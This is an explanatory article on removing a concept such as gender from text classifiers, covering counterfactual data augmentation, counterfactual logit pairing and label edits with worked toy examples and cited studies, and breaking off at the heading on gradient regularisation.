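# Removing a concept from a model by data augmentation, gradient regularisation and nullspace projection

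## What does it mean to remove a concept from a model?

Concept removal is a family of machine learning techniques for stopping a model from relying on a property of its input that should play no part in its task. The property might be the gender of the person a text describes, the dialect of a tweet, or the presence of a word like "never". Researchers call such a property a concept, and they call the model's intended prediction the main task. They remove concepts partly for fairness and partly for reliability, since a model that relies on an irrelevant property tends to fail where that property no longer correlates with the right answer.

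For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies covering 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. The simplest classifier, whose only input was which words occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. The researchers then changed only the gender cues, deleting first names and swapping words such as "he" and "she". Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the type of classifier, so the classifiers had learned to use gender. The biographies remain a standard test. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) used them with the language models LLaMA and DeepSeek in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

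### Encoders, representations and spurious correlation

A text classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns the input x into a list of numbers, z = h(x), called the representation. A classifier turns the representation into a prediction. The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one answer if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. Training adjusts the weights, and usually the encoder too, until the predictions fit the labels on a set of examples.

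Suppose the task is to tell surgeons from nurses, and the encoder produces only two numbers. The first is +1 for a surgeon and −1 for a nurse. The second is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the occupation number. One with weights (1, 0.5) also adds half the gender number, so a male surgeon scores 1.5 and a female surgeon 0.5. Both classifiers label everyone correctly, but the second classifier's prediction is less confident for the female surgeon than for the male surgeon.

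Training can arrive at the second classifier because gender helps with guessing. Take 1,000 biographies: 400 male surgeons, 100 female surgeons, 400 female nurses and 100 male nurses. Someone who knew only gender could name the occupation correctly 800 times. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, measure this with the predictive correlation κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree. With both labels coded as +1 or −1, their product is positive exactly when they agree:

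κ = Pr(task label × concept label > 0)

Here κ = 800/1,000 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the labels always agree, and 0.5 means no correlation. (That last reading needs at least one of the labels to split evenly, as both do here. If nine in ten examples carried +1 on each label, two unrelated labels would agree 82% of the time.)

Whether a correlation like this is "spurious" is a human judgement. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe the problem as a model's dependence on something in the input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. They explain that such correlations can come from a common cause or from selection. If books attract both warmer reviews and more generous readers, a cheerful tone will go along with "helpful" votes because the type of product affects both. Selection can create a correlation between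 genre and rating if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, since these may include only the excellent horror films but most of the romantic comedies, good or bad. Either correlation can be weaker in data from elsewhere.

### Which numbers carry the concept

A real representation has hundreds of unlabelled numbers, so we can't just look at it to see which ones carry a concept, as we can with gender in the toy encoder. We need a definition, and Kumar and colleagues give one based on intervention. They call a feature, meaning one of the numbers in the representation, concept-causal if it changes when we change the value of the concept and let the input change accordingly.

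In principle, we can find the concept-causal numbers by taking a woman's biography, writing the version that would have existed had its subject been a man, running both through the encoder, and seeing which numbers differ. A number can be correlated with gender without being concept-causal. In the population of 1,000, the occupation number predicts gender correctly 80% of the time, yet it stays at +1 when we change a surgeon's biography from a woman's to a man's.

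When an edit changes a concept in a text, it is hard to know what else should change with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that swapping the gender words in a biography shows only what the classifier would predict if that biography had used the other gender's words. It doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the person had been of the other gender, because men and women may describe the same career differently, and a faithful edit would have to change all of that as well. Kumar and colleagues think that nobody knows the correct edit for most sensitive or spurious concepts.

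### Unreadable, unused, or without effect on predictions

"Removing gender from the classifier" can mean that nobody can read gender from the representation, that the classifier doesn't use gender, or that the predictions don't depend on it. People easily confuse these meanings, but a method can achieve one without the others.

To test whether a concept can be read from a representation, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the concept from it. The probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with that of a constant guess. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that 53.7% of the biographies describe men, so a probe that always answered "man" would be 53.7% accurate. If no linear probe can beat the constant guess, the representation has linear guardedness. Full statistical independence is a stronger condition, under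 which no probe of any kind can beat the constant guess.

A representation can encode a concept that the classifier doesn't use. In the toy encoder, a probe with weights (0, 1) predicts gender perfectly from the second coordinate. The occupation classifier, with weights (1, 0), multiplies that coordinate by zero, so changing it doesn't affect the score.

A trained network can encode a concept that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. A probe still told past from present with about 83% accuracy on one of the models, against 50% for guessing, and it did no better on a model trained on an ordinary sample of the same size. Much of the information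 seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63% when the models started from random vectors instead.

Another way to test whether a model uses a concept is to delete the information and measure how the model's performance changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with the language model BERT. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy, from BERT's representation, whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for a constant guess. Yet after the information that linear probes could find about this property was deleted, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Kumar and colleagues object that deletion can also damage features the task needs, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model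 was using the concept. This objection weakens the parts-of-speech result but has little effect on the phrase result, where accuracy didn't drop. Elazar and colleagues allow, however, that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

The same caution about where a deletion is made applies to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), which trained very small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67, and deleting the directions they found did not reduce accuracy. Cutting the one attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner severely reduced performance. But further interventions indicated that the depth information helps to set up that link, so the deletion result suggests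 only that this information was not necessary at the point of deletion.

As for the predictions, Veitch and colleagues give the exact condition, which they call counterfactual invariance. Write X(c) for the input as it would have been had the concept taken the value c. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(c)) = f(X(c′)) for every pair of values c and c′

Strictly, the condition allows exceptions of probability zero. A classifier that puts no weight on any concept-causal feature meets it automatically, because changing the concept doesn't change the features the classifier uses. A classifier that does put weight on concept-causal features can also meet the condition, since the effects of two gender features with opposite weights may cancel out.

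Checking invariance by comparing predictions across groups can wrongly fail an invariant model or pass one that uses the concept. A perfect classifier for the 1,000 biographies would label 400 of the 500 men and 100 of the 500 women as surgeons. Its output would correlate with gender even though it ignores gender, because occupation correlates with gender. But it would treat men and women *with the same occupation* the same. Veitch and colleagues prove that the statistical pattern to expect from an invariant predictor depends on what causes what. If the label shapes the text, as a film's rating shapes its review (and as an occupation presumably shapes a biography), predictions should be independent of the concept among examples with the same label. If the text produces the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links label and concept, predictions should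 be independent of the concept across all examples. The pattern is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well.

Even when linear probes can't read a concept, a model's predictions may still reveal it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that this can happen when a classifier has more than two possible answers, because several linear boundaries together may separate groups that a linear probe cannot. This result applies to a classifier for 28 occupations.

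### What successful removal requires

Kumar and colleagues require a method to remove the concept-causal features and leave the features that serve the main task undamaged. Without the second requirement the problem would be trivial, since replacing every representation with zeros removes gender perfectly. They consider some leftover concept tolerable in practice, and most want to avoid destroying task features that happen to correlate with the concept.

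Whether both requirements can be met depends on the goal. In the toy encoder, deleting the second number meets both, because it leaves no feature that responds to gender and keeps the occupation number intact. A probe will still predict gender with 80% accuracy, though, by predicting "man" for surgeons and "woman" for nurses. Reducing the probe to chance would require damaging the occupation number. Simai and colleagues, who define erasure as statistical independence, acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible if the information worth keeping is entangled with the concept. Their guarantees therefore assume that the two are independent, which they call idealised, and they warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". On the interventional definition, both requirements can be met however high κ is, provided that separate features carry the task and the concept.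 That seems a good reason to prefer this definition, at least where the intervention is possible.

### Measuring reliance on a concept

Where someone can edit the concept in the input, the most direct measure is ΔProb, the change in the model's predicted probability when only the concept changes. For an input x and its edited copy x′,

ΔProb = |p(x) − p(x′)|

and the average over a test set describes the classifier as a whole. The toy classifier with weights (1, 0.5) gives a male surgeon a score of 1.5 and a female surgeon 0.5. The usual conversion of a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns these into 0.82 and 0.62, so ΔProb is about 0.20. For weights (1, 0) it is zero.

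Kumar and colleagues could compute ΔProb only on artificial sentences of their own making. The task there was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length, which they controlled by adding the word "pad" ten times. For real text they needed a measure that requires no edits, and they built one around a clean classifier, meaning a main-task classifier that doesn't use the concept. To get one, they train only on examples that share a single value of the concept: only tweets by women, say, or only sentences with no negation word. A property that never varies cannot help to tell the answers apart. (This takes away the incentive to use the concept, which is a little short of proving that its weight is zero.)

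The spuriousness score ψ then compares a classifier f with the clean one on the examples that break the correlation, in this case the female surgeons and the male nurses:

ψ(f) = |1 − A(f) / A(clean)|

where A is accuracy on those examples alone. Suppose that the clean classifier gets 160 of the 200 right and f gets 120. Then ψ = |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25. Overall accuracy can point the other way. If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time throughout, it scores 800 out of 1,000, whereas f, by exploiting gender, might get 760 of the 800 typical cases and finish with 880.

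The score depends only on mistakes, so the toy classifier with weights (1, 0.5), which makes none, gets ψ = 0 despite a ΔProb of 0.20. Because ψ uses an absolute value, a classifier that does *better* than the clean one on the unusual cases also gets a positive score. On the artificial sentences, where Kumar and colleagues could compute both measures, their correlation was 0.83. That is decent support for using ψ where ΔProb can't be computed, though it comes from a single, very simple dataset.

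### Where the three methods act

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data by adding copies of examples with the concept edited. Gradient regularisation changes the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, by adding a penalty for sensitivity to the concept. Nullspace projection changes the model's representation by deleting the directions that a probe uses to predict the concept. Kumar and colleagues accept that augmentation and gradient regularisation can work when the removal can be simulated in the input. Researchers turned to methods like nullspace projection for concepts that can't be edited by changing the words.

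## How does counterfactual data augmentation remove a concept, and when does it fail?

Counterfactual data augmentation can use two kinds of edit to stop the concept from helping to predict the label. A concept edit changes the concept and keeps the label, for example by turning a biography of a male surgeon into a biography of a female surgeon. A label edit changes the label and leaves the rest alone, for example by turning a scathing review of a horror film into a glowing review of the same film. Both require knowing which words express the thing being changed, and much of the trouble with label edits comes from people changing only some of the words that express the label.

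### Changing the concept and keeping the label

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, define the method for any edit c that changes the concept. From a dataset D of inputs x and labels y, they build

D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

so every example gains a copy with an edited input and the original label.

Suppose a set of 1,000 biographies contains 450 male surgeons and 450 female nurses, which are the aligned examples, and 50 female surgeons and 50 male nurses, which are unaligned. The predictive correlation κ is 0.9. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each biography with the gender swapped, so the 900 aligned biographies yield 900 unaligned copies, and the 100 unaligned biographies yield 100 aligned copies. The enlarged set has 1,000 of each, and κ falls to 0.5. It would be 0.5 whatever its starting value, because each example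 adds one copy of the opposite type.

The toy encoder from the previous section, with one number for occupation and one for gender, shows how augmentation changes the weights that training produces. A common training loss for an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the correct answer. With weights (1, 0), m is 1 for every example and the loss is 0.313. With weights (1, 0.5), m is 1.5 for an aligned example and 0.5 for an unaligned one, with losses of 0.201 and 0.474. On the original biographies, the second classifier's average loss is 0.9 × 0.201 + 0.1 × 0.474 = 0.229, which is lower than 0.313, so training moves towards using gender. On the augmented set, its average loss is 0.338, which is higher than 0.313. Because the loss curve bends upwards, a gender weight always raises the loss on the unaligned half by more than it lowers the loss on the aligned half.

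Lu and colleagues tested counterfactual data augmentation on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a model scores how likely it is that "he" is the doctor. They measured the bias for an occupation as the difference between that score and the score for "she", and averaged its size over many occupations. Augmentation cut the average by 66% in one model (from 3.00 to 1.03) and by 68% in another (from 2.95 to 0.93), while accuracy on the task changed by at most 0.2 points. Without augmentation, the bias grew during training as the loss fell, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

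About a third of the bias survived, and the edits may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues swapped words from a list of pairs (he and she, actor and actress), but left a gendered word alone if it referred to somebody named in the text, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". Each exception leaves an example without a swapped counterpart. On a separate language-modelling task, swapping reduced the bias by 85% without the exceptions and by 46% with them. But Lu and colleagues measured bias with the same swaps, so the 85% partly reflects training on the edits used in the test.

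### What a word swap leaves behind

An edit that changes only some of the words that express a concept leaves the others as predictive as before. Suppose the word list swaps pronouns but not first names. The name agrees with the occupation in 900 of the 1,000 biographies above and in 900 of their copies, because the copies keep the names. Pronouns now have a κ of 0.5 but names still have a κ of 0.9, so training still encourages the model to use names but not pronouns. The same is true of women's colleges, sports teams and anything else the list omits.

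Longer word lists can also introduce errors. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example from *Bias in Bios*, where a dictionary that covers names turned Amy, who received her Bachelor of Science, into Frank, who received his Spinster of Science. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that swapping is popular because it is simple, but that the word lists can be expensive to compile and the copies roughly double the training data. Researchers are still working on the edits, for example in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

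English is an easy case because few of its words change with gender. Making the Spanish *el ingeniero experto* ("the skilled engineer") feminine requires changing all three words, to *la ingeniera experta*. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) automated this in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. Their program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, uses a probabilistic model of grammatical agreement to infer which other words must change, and generates the new forms. It got about 90% of the word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

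They then compared the probabilities a language model assigned to phrases such as "the good male engineer" and "the good female engineer". Training on the augmented text reduced the imbalance by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. The program can fail on a sentence such as *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer") by making "engineer" feminine but leaving "writer" masculine. This happens because nouns joined by "and" can differ in gender, and the program doesn't detect that both refer to one person.

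### Penalising disagreement within a pair

Even a complete edit doesn't force a classifier to give both members of a pair the same score. If one scores 5 in favour of the right answer and the other scores 3, their losses are only 0.007 and 0.049, so ordinary training has little left to correct even though the concept still changes the score by 2.

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution. It argues that augmentation works by changing which features a network learns easily. If most of the cows in the training photographs face right, a network may learn what a right-facing cow looks like and memorise the photographs of left-facing ones. Adding mirror images makes left-facing cows common enough to learn. The network then recognises cows facing either way, but it may still respond differently to a picture without a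 cow and its mirror image.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, therefore penalise the disagreement directly. Their example is a classifier of toxic comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Write g(x) for the classifier's score before its conversion into a probability, and x′ for a copy of x with a different identity word. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, minimises

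Σ J(x, y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the ordinary loss and λ sets how much agreement matters. In the example above, the second term would contribute 2λ until the scores met.

They compared pairing with plain augmentation and with "blindness", which replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. They trained with 35 identity words and held out 12 others and three two-word terms. The gap in the table is the average ΔProb when one identity word replaces another in a short non-toxic comment.

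| Method | Gap, training words | Gap, held-out words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Augmentation barely reduced the gap, and even increased it from 0.180 to 0.226 on a set of artificial non-toxic sentences. Pairing almost closed it, with a gap of 0.007 even at λ = 1. An overall measure of accuracy stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for all the methods. But most of the gap remained for words that were not on the training list because, as with the omitted first names, the penalty can only act on the edits that somebody supplies.

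Sometimes the two members of a pair should get different predictions. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They examined 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected model caught and the model with λ = 5 missed. One of the researchers judged that changing the identity word would change the correct label in 27 of them. None of the 20 comments that only the λ = 5 model classified correctly were of this type.

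Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments, where asymmetry should be rarer, didn't solve this. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, although a gap was justified for some of them. This seems to be because training made the identity words nearly interchangeable inside the model. With λ = 5, the average similarity between their word vectors (1 means they point the same way) rose from 0.25 to 0.87, and the restricted penalty produced 0.81. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), which applies the same loss to hate speech, lists stereotyped sentences that become less likely when the group changes and so are obvious candidates for different treatment.

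Garg and colleagues used a loss that compares outputs, so even when the outputs for x and x′ match, a new classifier trained on the representation may still use the concept. A stricter loss would penalise the distance between the representations h(x) and h(x′). If these coincide, no classifier built on them can tell x from x′. The stricter loss would also do more damage with an asymmetric pair, since it would remove from the representation a distinction that the task needs.

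### Changing the label and leaving the rest alone

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst ever scenes" in a sports film to the "wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Each revision took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. The project produced 2,440 pairs of reviews, 1,707 of them for training, and several thousand edits for a second task.

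The counting works as it did for gender, with the roles reversed. If 80 of 100 reviews of horror films are negative, the edited copies add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, still about horror films. The word "horror" then appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. Linear classifiers trained only on the original reviews treated "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a bad review, and "romantic" and "especially" as signs of a good one. Training on both the original and edited reviews removed these associations.

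A major advantage of a label edit over a concept edit is that it breaks the correlation between the label and everything the editor leaves unchanged. This includes properties that nobody had to list, such as "horror", properties that nobody thought of, and perhaps some that no change of words could express.

A fair test compares models trained on equal amounts of data. BERT classified 90.2% of new original reviews correctly when trained on 3,414 original reviews, and 88.5% when trained on 1,707 original reviews and their 1,707 revisions. Accuracy fell slightly because genre helps to predict the sentiment of IMDb reviews. Training with revisions improved accuracy on text from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews, and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets. Across five types of model and these three sources, it gave higher accuracy in 14 of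 15 comparisons.

The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often predict the answer without the premise, because workers who write contradictions tend to use words like "no". A network given only the hypotheses got 60.2% right after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, compared with 34.7% for always giving the most common answer. After training on an equally large set that included edits, it got 44.0%. The editors had written new premises for existing hypotheses, so the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels and no longer determined the answer by itself.

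### Why label edits can help: a linear model

In a follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, ask why a model would use a word like "horror" at all if it can also see the words of praise and blame. Their model has a causal feature x₁ (say, praise), a non-causal feature x₂ (say, genre) and a hidden common cause z. The label depends only on x₁:

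x₁ = bz + u₁  x₂ = cz + u₂  y = ax₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent random noise. Fitting y to x₁ and x₂ by least squares gives weights of a and 0, because genre correlates with the label but adds no information about it once x₁ is known.

Now suppose that the model sees x₁ only through a noisy measurement. Set a, b, c and the variances of z and the u terms to 1, and let the measurement noise have variance s. The weights become

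3/(3 + 2s) on the measured x₁, and s/(3 + 2s) on x₂

With s = 1 these are 0.6 and 0.2. As s grows, the weight on praise goes to 0 and the weight on genre rises towards 0.5. Genre is now useful because it carries information about z, and so about the part of x₁ that the noise has hidden. Reviews aren't literally measured with noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data has only imperfect features to work with, and that this has a similar effect.

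A label edit cuts the link. The editor writes whatever praise or blame the new label requires, regardless of genre, so in the combined data x₂ is uncorrelated with both x₁ and y. The least-squares weight on x₂ is proportional to

Var(x₁)·Cov(x₂, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₁, y)

and both terms are now zero. Adding measurement noise to x₁ doesn't bring either of them back.

Kaushik and colleagues also consider the reverse direction, in which a reviewer's opinion causes the words. In that case the model puts weight on genre even when there is no measurement error, because praise is an imperfect sign of the opinion and genre provides further evidence of it. Editing still removes the correlation between genre and opinion. They describe their analysis as speculative, and real text doesn't divide neatly into two variables.

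It does predict, though, that if the words editors change are like x₁, replacing them with random words will push a model towards the non-causal features and reduce its accuracy most on data from other sources. Replacing the *other* words should do comparatively little harm on that data, and might help. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the edited reviews and on an older set in which people had highlighted the words that justify the label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the words of one type in the training data. Longformer is a language model for long documents.

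| Model and reviews | Marked words replaced: IMDb | Marked words replaced: Yelp | Other words replaced: IMDb | Other words replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, edited reviews | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited reviews | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Linear, highlighted reviews | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer, highlighted reviews | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |

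In every row, replacing the words people had marked did more damage on Yelp than on IMDb, while replacing the other words did less damage on Yelp. Accuracy on Yelp rose in only two of the four rows. The pattern did not appear when an algorithm chose the words using a network's attention or its sensitivity to each word, so people seem to have picked out something that these automatic methods missed.

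The test on natural language inference is harder to interpret. Replacing the marked words lowered BERT's score by about 20 points on similar data and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on other datasets. Replacing the rest lowered it by 6.2 points on similar data and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the other datasets. But the test included only pairs with at least ten marked words. In many of these, the marked words outnumbered the others, so replacing them destroyed more of the text.

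In the same paper, Kaushik and colleagues tested whether a program could do the editors' work. They used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, and trained four types of classifier on the results. Every type did better on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp when trained on the human edits than when trained on any system's edits. The researchers say the automatic edits often worked better than the same amount of original data, but their results show this in only 8 of 48 comparisons, and none of the eight was on Amazon. The systems date from 2017 to 2020, and today's language models write far better edits.

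An automatic editor can also change the wrong words. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) describe a beer review that praises both smell and taste but is labelled only for smell. If the editor reverses the remark about taste and flips the label, the copy pairs a good smell with a bad smell score, which weakens the correct association and leaves the spurious one intact. They calculate that if smell and taste are equally informative about the label, augmentation helps only when fewer than half of the edits are wrong. This threshold is higher if taste is more informative than smell, and lower if it is less informative.

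### When editors change only some of the right words

Even if every edit changes words that matter, the editors may leave other words unchanged that matter just as much. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that this can make the edited data worse than the unedited data.

In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Robust features, whose relation to the label is stable, have mean yμᵣ, and spurious features have mean yμₛ, with random noise around both. Without edits, least squares can't tell robust from spurious and puts weight on both. A complete edit moves all the robust features to the other class's mean, a shift of −2yμᵣ, and leaves the spurious features alone. Training on the originals and the copies together then gives the weights

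[Σᵣ⁻¹μᵣ, 0]

where Σᵣ is the covariance matrix of the robust features. These are exactly the weights of the ideal model, the one that ignores the spurious features.

If the editors change only some of the robust features, the rest stay the same when the label flips, just as "horror" did. Their correlation with the label disappears, and their weights go to zero along with those of the spurious features. Joshi and He give the example of a premise about a woman whose two children are eating pizza. An editor can contradict it by saying that the two children are drinking something or that there are three children. If all the edits in the training set change the verb, the model learns that the number of children doesn't matter.

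The model then stops using the spurious features but also the robust features that the editors left unchanged, so whether it improves depends on how much of the robust signal they edited. Joshi and He assume unit variances, give both the robust and the spurious means a length of 1, and test on data without the spurious correlation. They derive that incomplete edits do worse than none if the squared length of the edited part of the robust mean, μᵣ, is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. On that figure, editors could cover three quarters of the robust signal and still do harm. Solving the model directly from the same assumptions gives a threshold of 0.5 instead, so the exact threshold is less certain than the effect. The mean squared difference from the ideal model's score is 0.17 with no edits, 0.30 when edits cover a quarter of the signal, and zero when they cover all of it.

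Earlier data had hinted that real edits are incomplete. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average. Evidently a review can be reversed in many ways, and each worker used only some of them.

To test the idea on real edits, Joshi and He sorted the human edits of natural language inference examples by type. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 unedited examples plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows the accuracy (%) on edits of each type.

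| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.16 | 74.94 | 76.77 | 74.36 | 69.25 | 65.76 |
| Word replacements | 79.70 | 68.61 | 71.46 | 69.90 | 66.00 | 61.76 |
| Insertions | 67.83 | 79.30 | 70.53 | 66.31 | 55.00 | 69.75 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.14 | 76.43 | 75.31 | 71.26 | 66.75 | 70.16 |

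Training on insertions helped with insertions and with deletions, which are insertions in reverse. But a model trained on insertions scored only 55.00% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.25% for one trained on unedited data. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the other kinds of edit.

The edits helped more on a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training with word replacements beat training on the unedited data on all five types of edit tested, and only training with negations did slightly worse on some. Edits made up 683 of the 9,427 training examples, so the model could still learn from the unedited examples about features that the edits missed. Accuracy on MNLI, a dataset of inference problems from more varied sources, also rose when Joshi and He included more types of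 edit while keeping the inference training data at 1,400 examples.

### How edits can add spurious correlations

People who edit quickly fall into habits, which a model can then learn. For example, the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to add "not". Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were already mostly contradictions in the original inference data, and that the edits made this imbalance worse, even though the presence of a negation word is the sort of concept that augmentation is supposed to remove. Models trained on the edited data did worse than models trained on unedited data when a negation word appeared but the answer was *not* contradiction. They scored 49.6% rather than 57.5% on an artificial test, and 55.7% rather than 63.3% on natural examples.

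The edits worsened a second imbalance in the data. When the premise contained nearly all the words of the hypothesis, the hypothesis now followed from it even more often than before. It is unclear whether this changed the models' behaviour, because models trained on edited data and models trained on unedited data both scored below 10% on the test designed to expose reliance on word overlap.

Editing the concept is safer than editing the label in this respect, because a label edit must change positive and negative examples in different ways. Swapping every "he" for "she" and every "she" for "he" applies the same rule to examples with either label, so the editing leaves no trace that predicts the label.

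### Do human label edits earn their cost?

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether counterfactual edits help more than the same number of ordinary examples. The inference dataset of Kaushik and colleagues has 8,300 training examples, of which 1,700 are originals and the rest are edits. RoBERTa trained on this dataset did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals did help, but so did adding ordinary examples. On a test that attaches the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the model trained on the edited data did worse than even the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

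Part of the explanation is that a minimal edit repeats most of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Earlier research had suggested that editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one. If so, Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data. They still recommend edits for *testing* models, and suggest that experts might guide workers to write edits that target particular shortcuts.

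Joshi and He offer their theory partly as an answer to this. In their experiments on MNLI, edits improved accuracy when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, but ordinary data did better as the set grew. Additional edits may repeat the same few changes, while ordinary examples keep bringing in new kinds of robust feature. On this view, Huang and colleagues measured the limits of a particular set of edits, and more varied edits might do better.

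Another answer is that the task matters. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) studied sentiment, sexism and hate speech in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* They also kept the training sets equal in size by replacing ordinary examples with edited ones. On all three tasks, BERT got worse on data like its training data and better on data from elsewhere. For sexism, its average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on outside data and fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on familiar data. For sentiment, the gain on outside data was only 0.02. Edits that acted directly on the thing to be detected, such as removing a gender word from a sexist remark, worked better than general edits such as adding a negation. So did a varied mixture of edits.

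These findings are compatible, plausibly because the tasks differ. A few words usually carry the sentiment of a review or the abuse in a comment, so an editor who changes those words has changed most of the relevant features. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on almost any word in either, so an edit nearly always leaves some robust features unchanged. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying only the task.

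These results all come from the models of their time, and they suggest that label edits help less as models get stronger. In Joshi and He's tests on MNLI, label edits made almost no difference to BERT (60.2% with edits, 59.7% without) and hurt the stronger RoBERTa (70.0% with edits, 73.8% without). A model pretrained on a lot of text may need less help distinguishing praise from genre. Kaushik and colleagues also found that BERT relied less on such cues than simpler classifiers did.

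Researchers have continued to use the human edits, mostly to develop new training methods. *PairCFR* (2024) trains on the same reviews and inference problems with a contrastive loss, which compares examples with one another as well as with their labels. Researchers have also applied label edits to images. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues used an algorithm to alter photographs of birds just enough to change a classifier's answer, while keeping them plausible as pictures of the new class. They chose the new class at random, so that the background no longer predicted it, and trained a fresh classifier on the altered pictures with the new labels. In the standard version of this task, water birds mostly appear over water, and the hardest cases are water birds on land. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from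 65.0% with ordinary training to 76.1%. On a second dataset, of large dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors, training on these pictures worked better than training on other kinds of altered picture, but no better than ordinary training.

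## How does gradient regularisation remove a concept?

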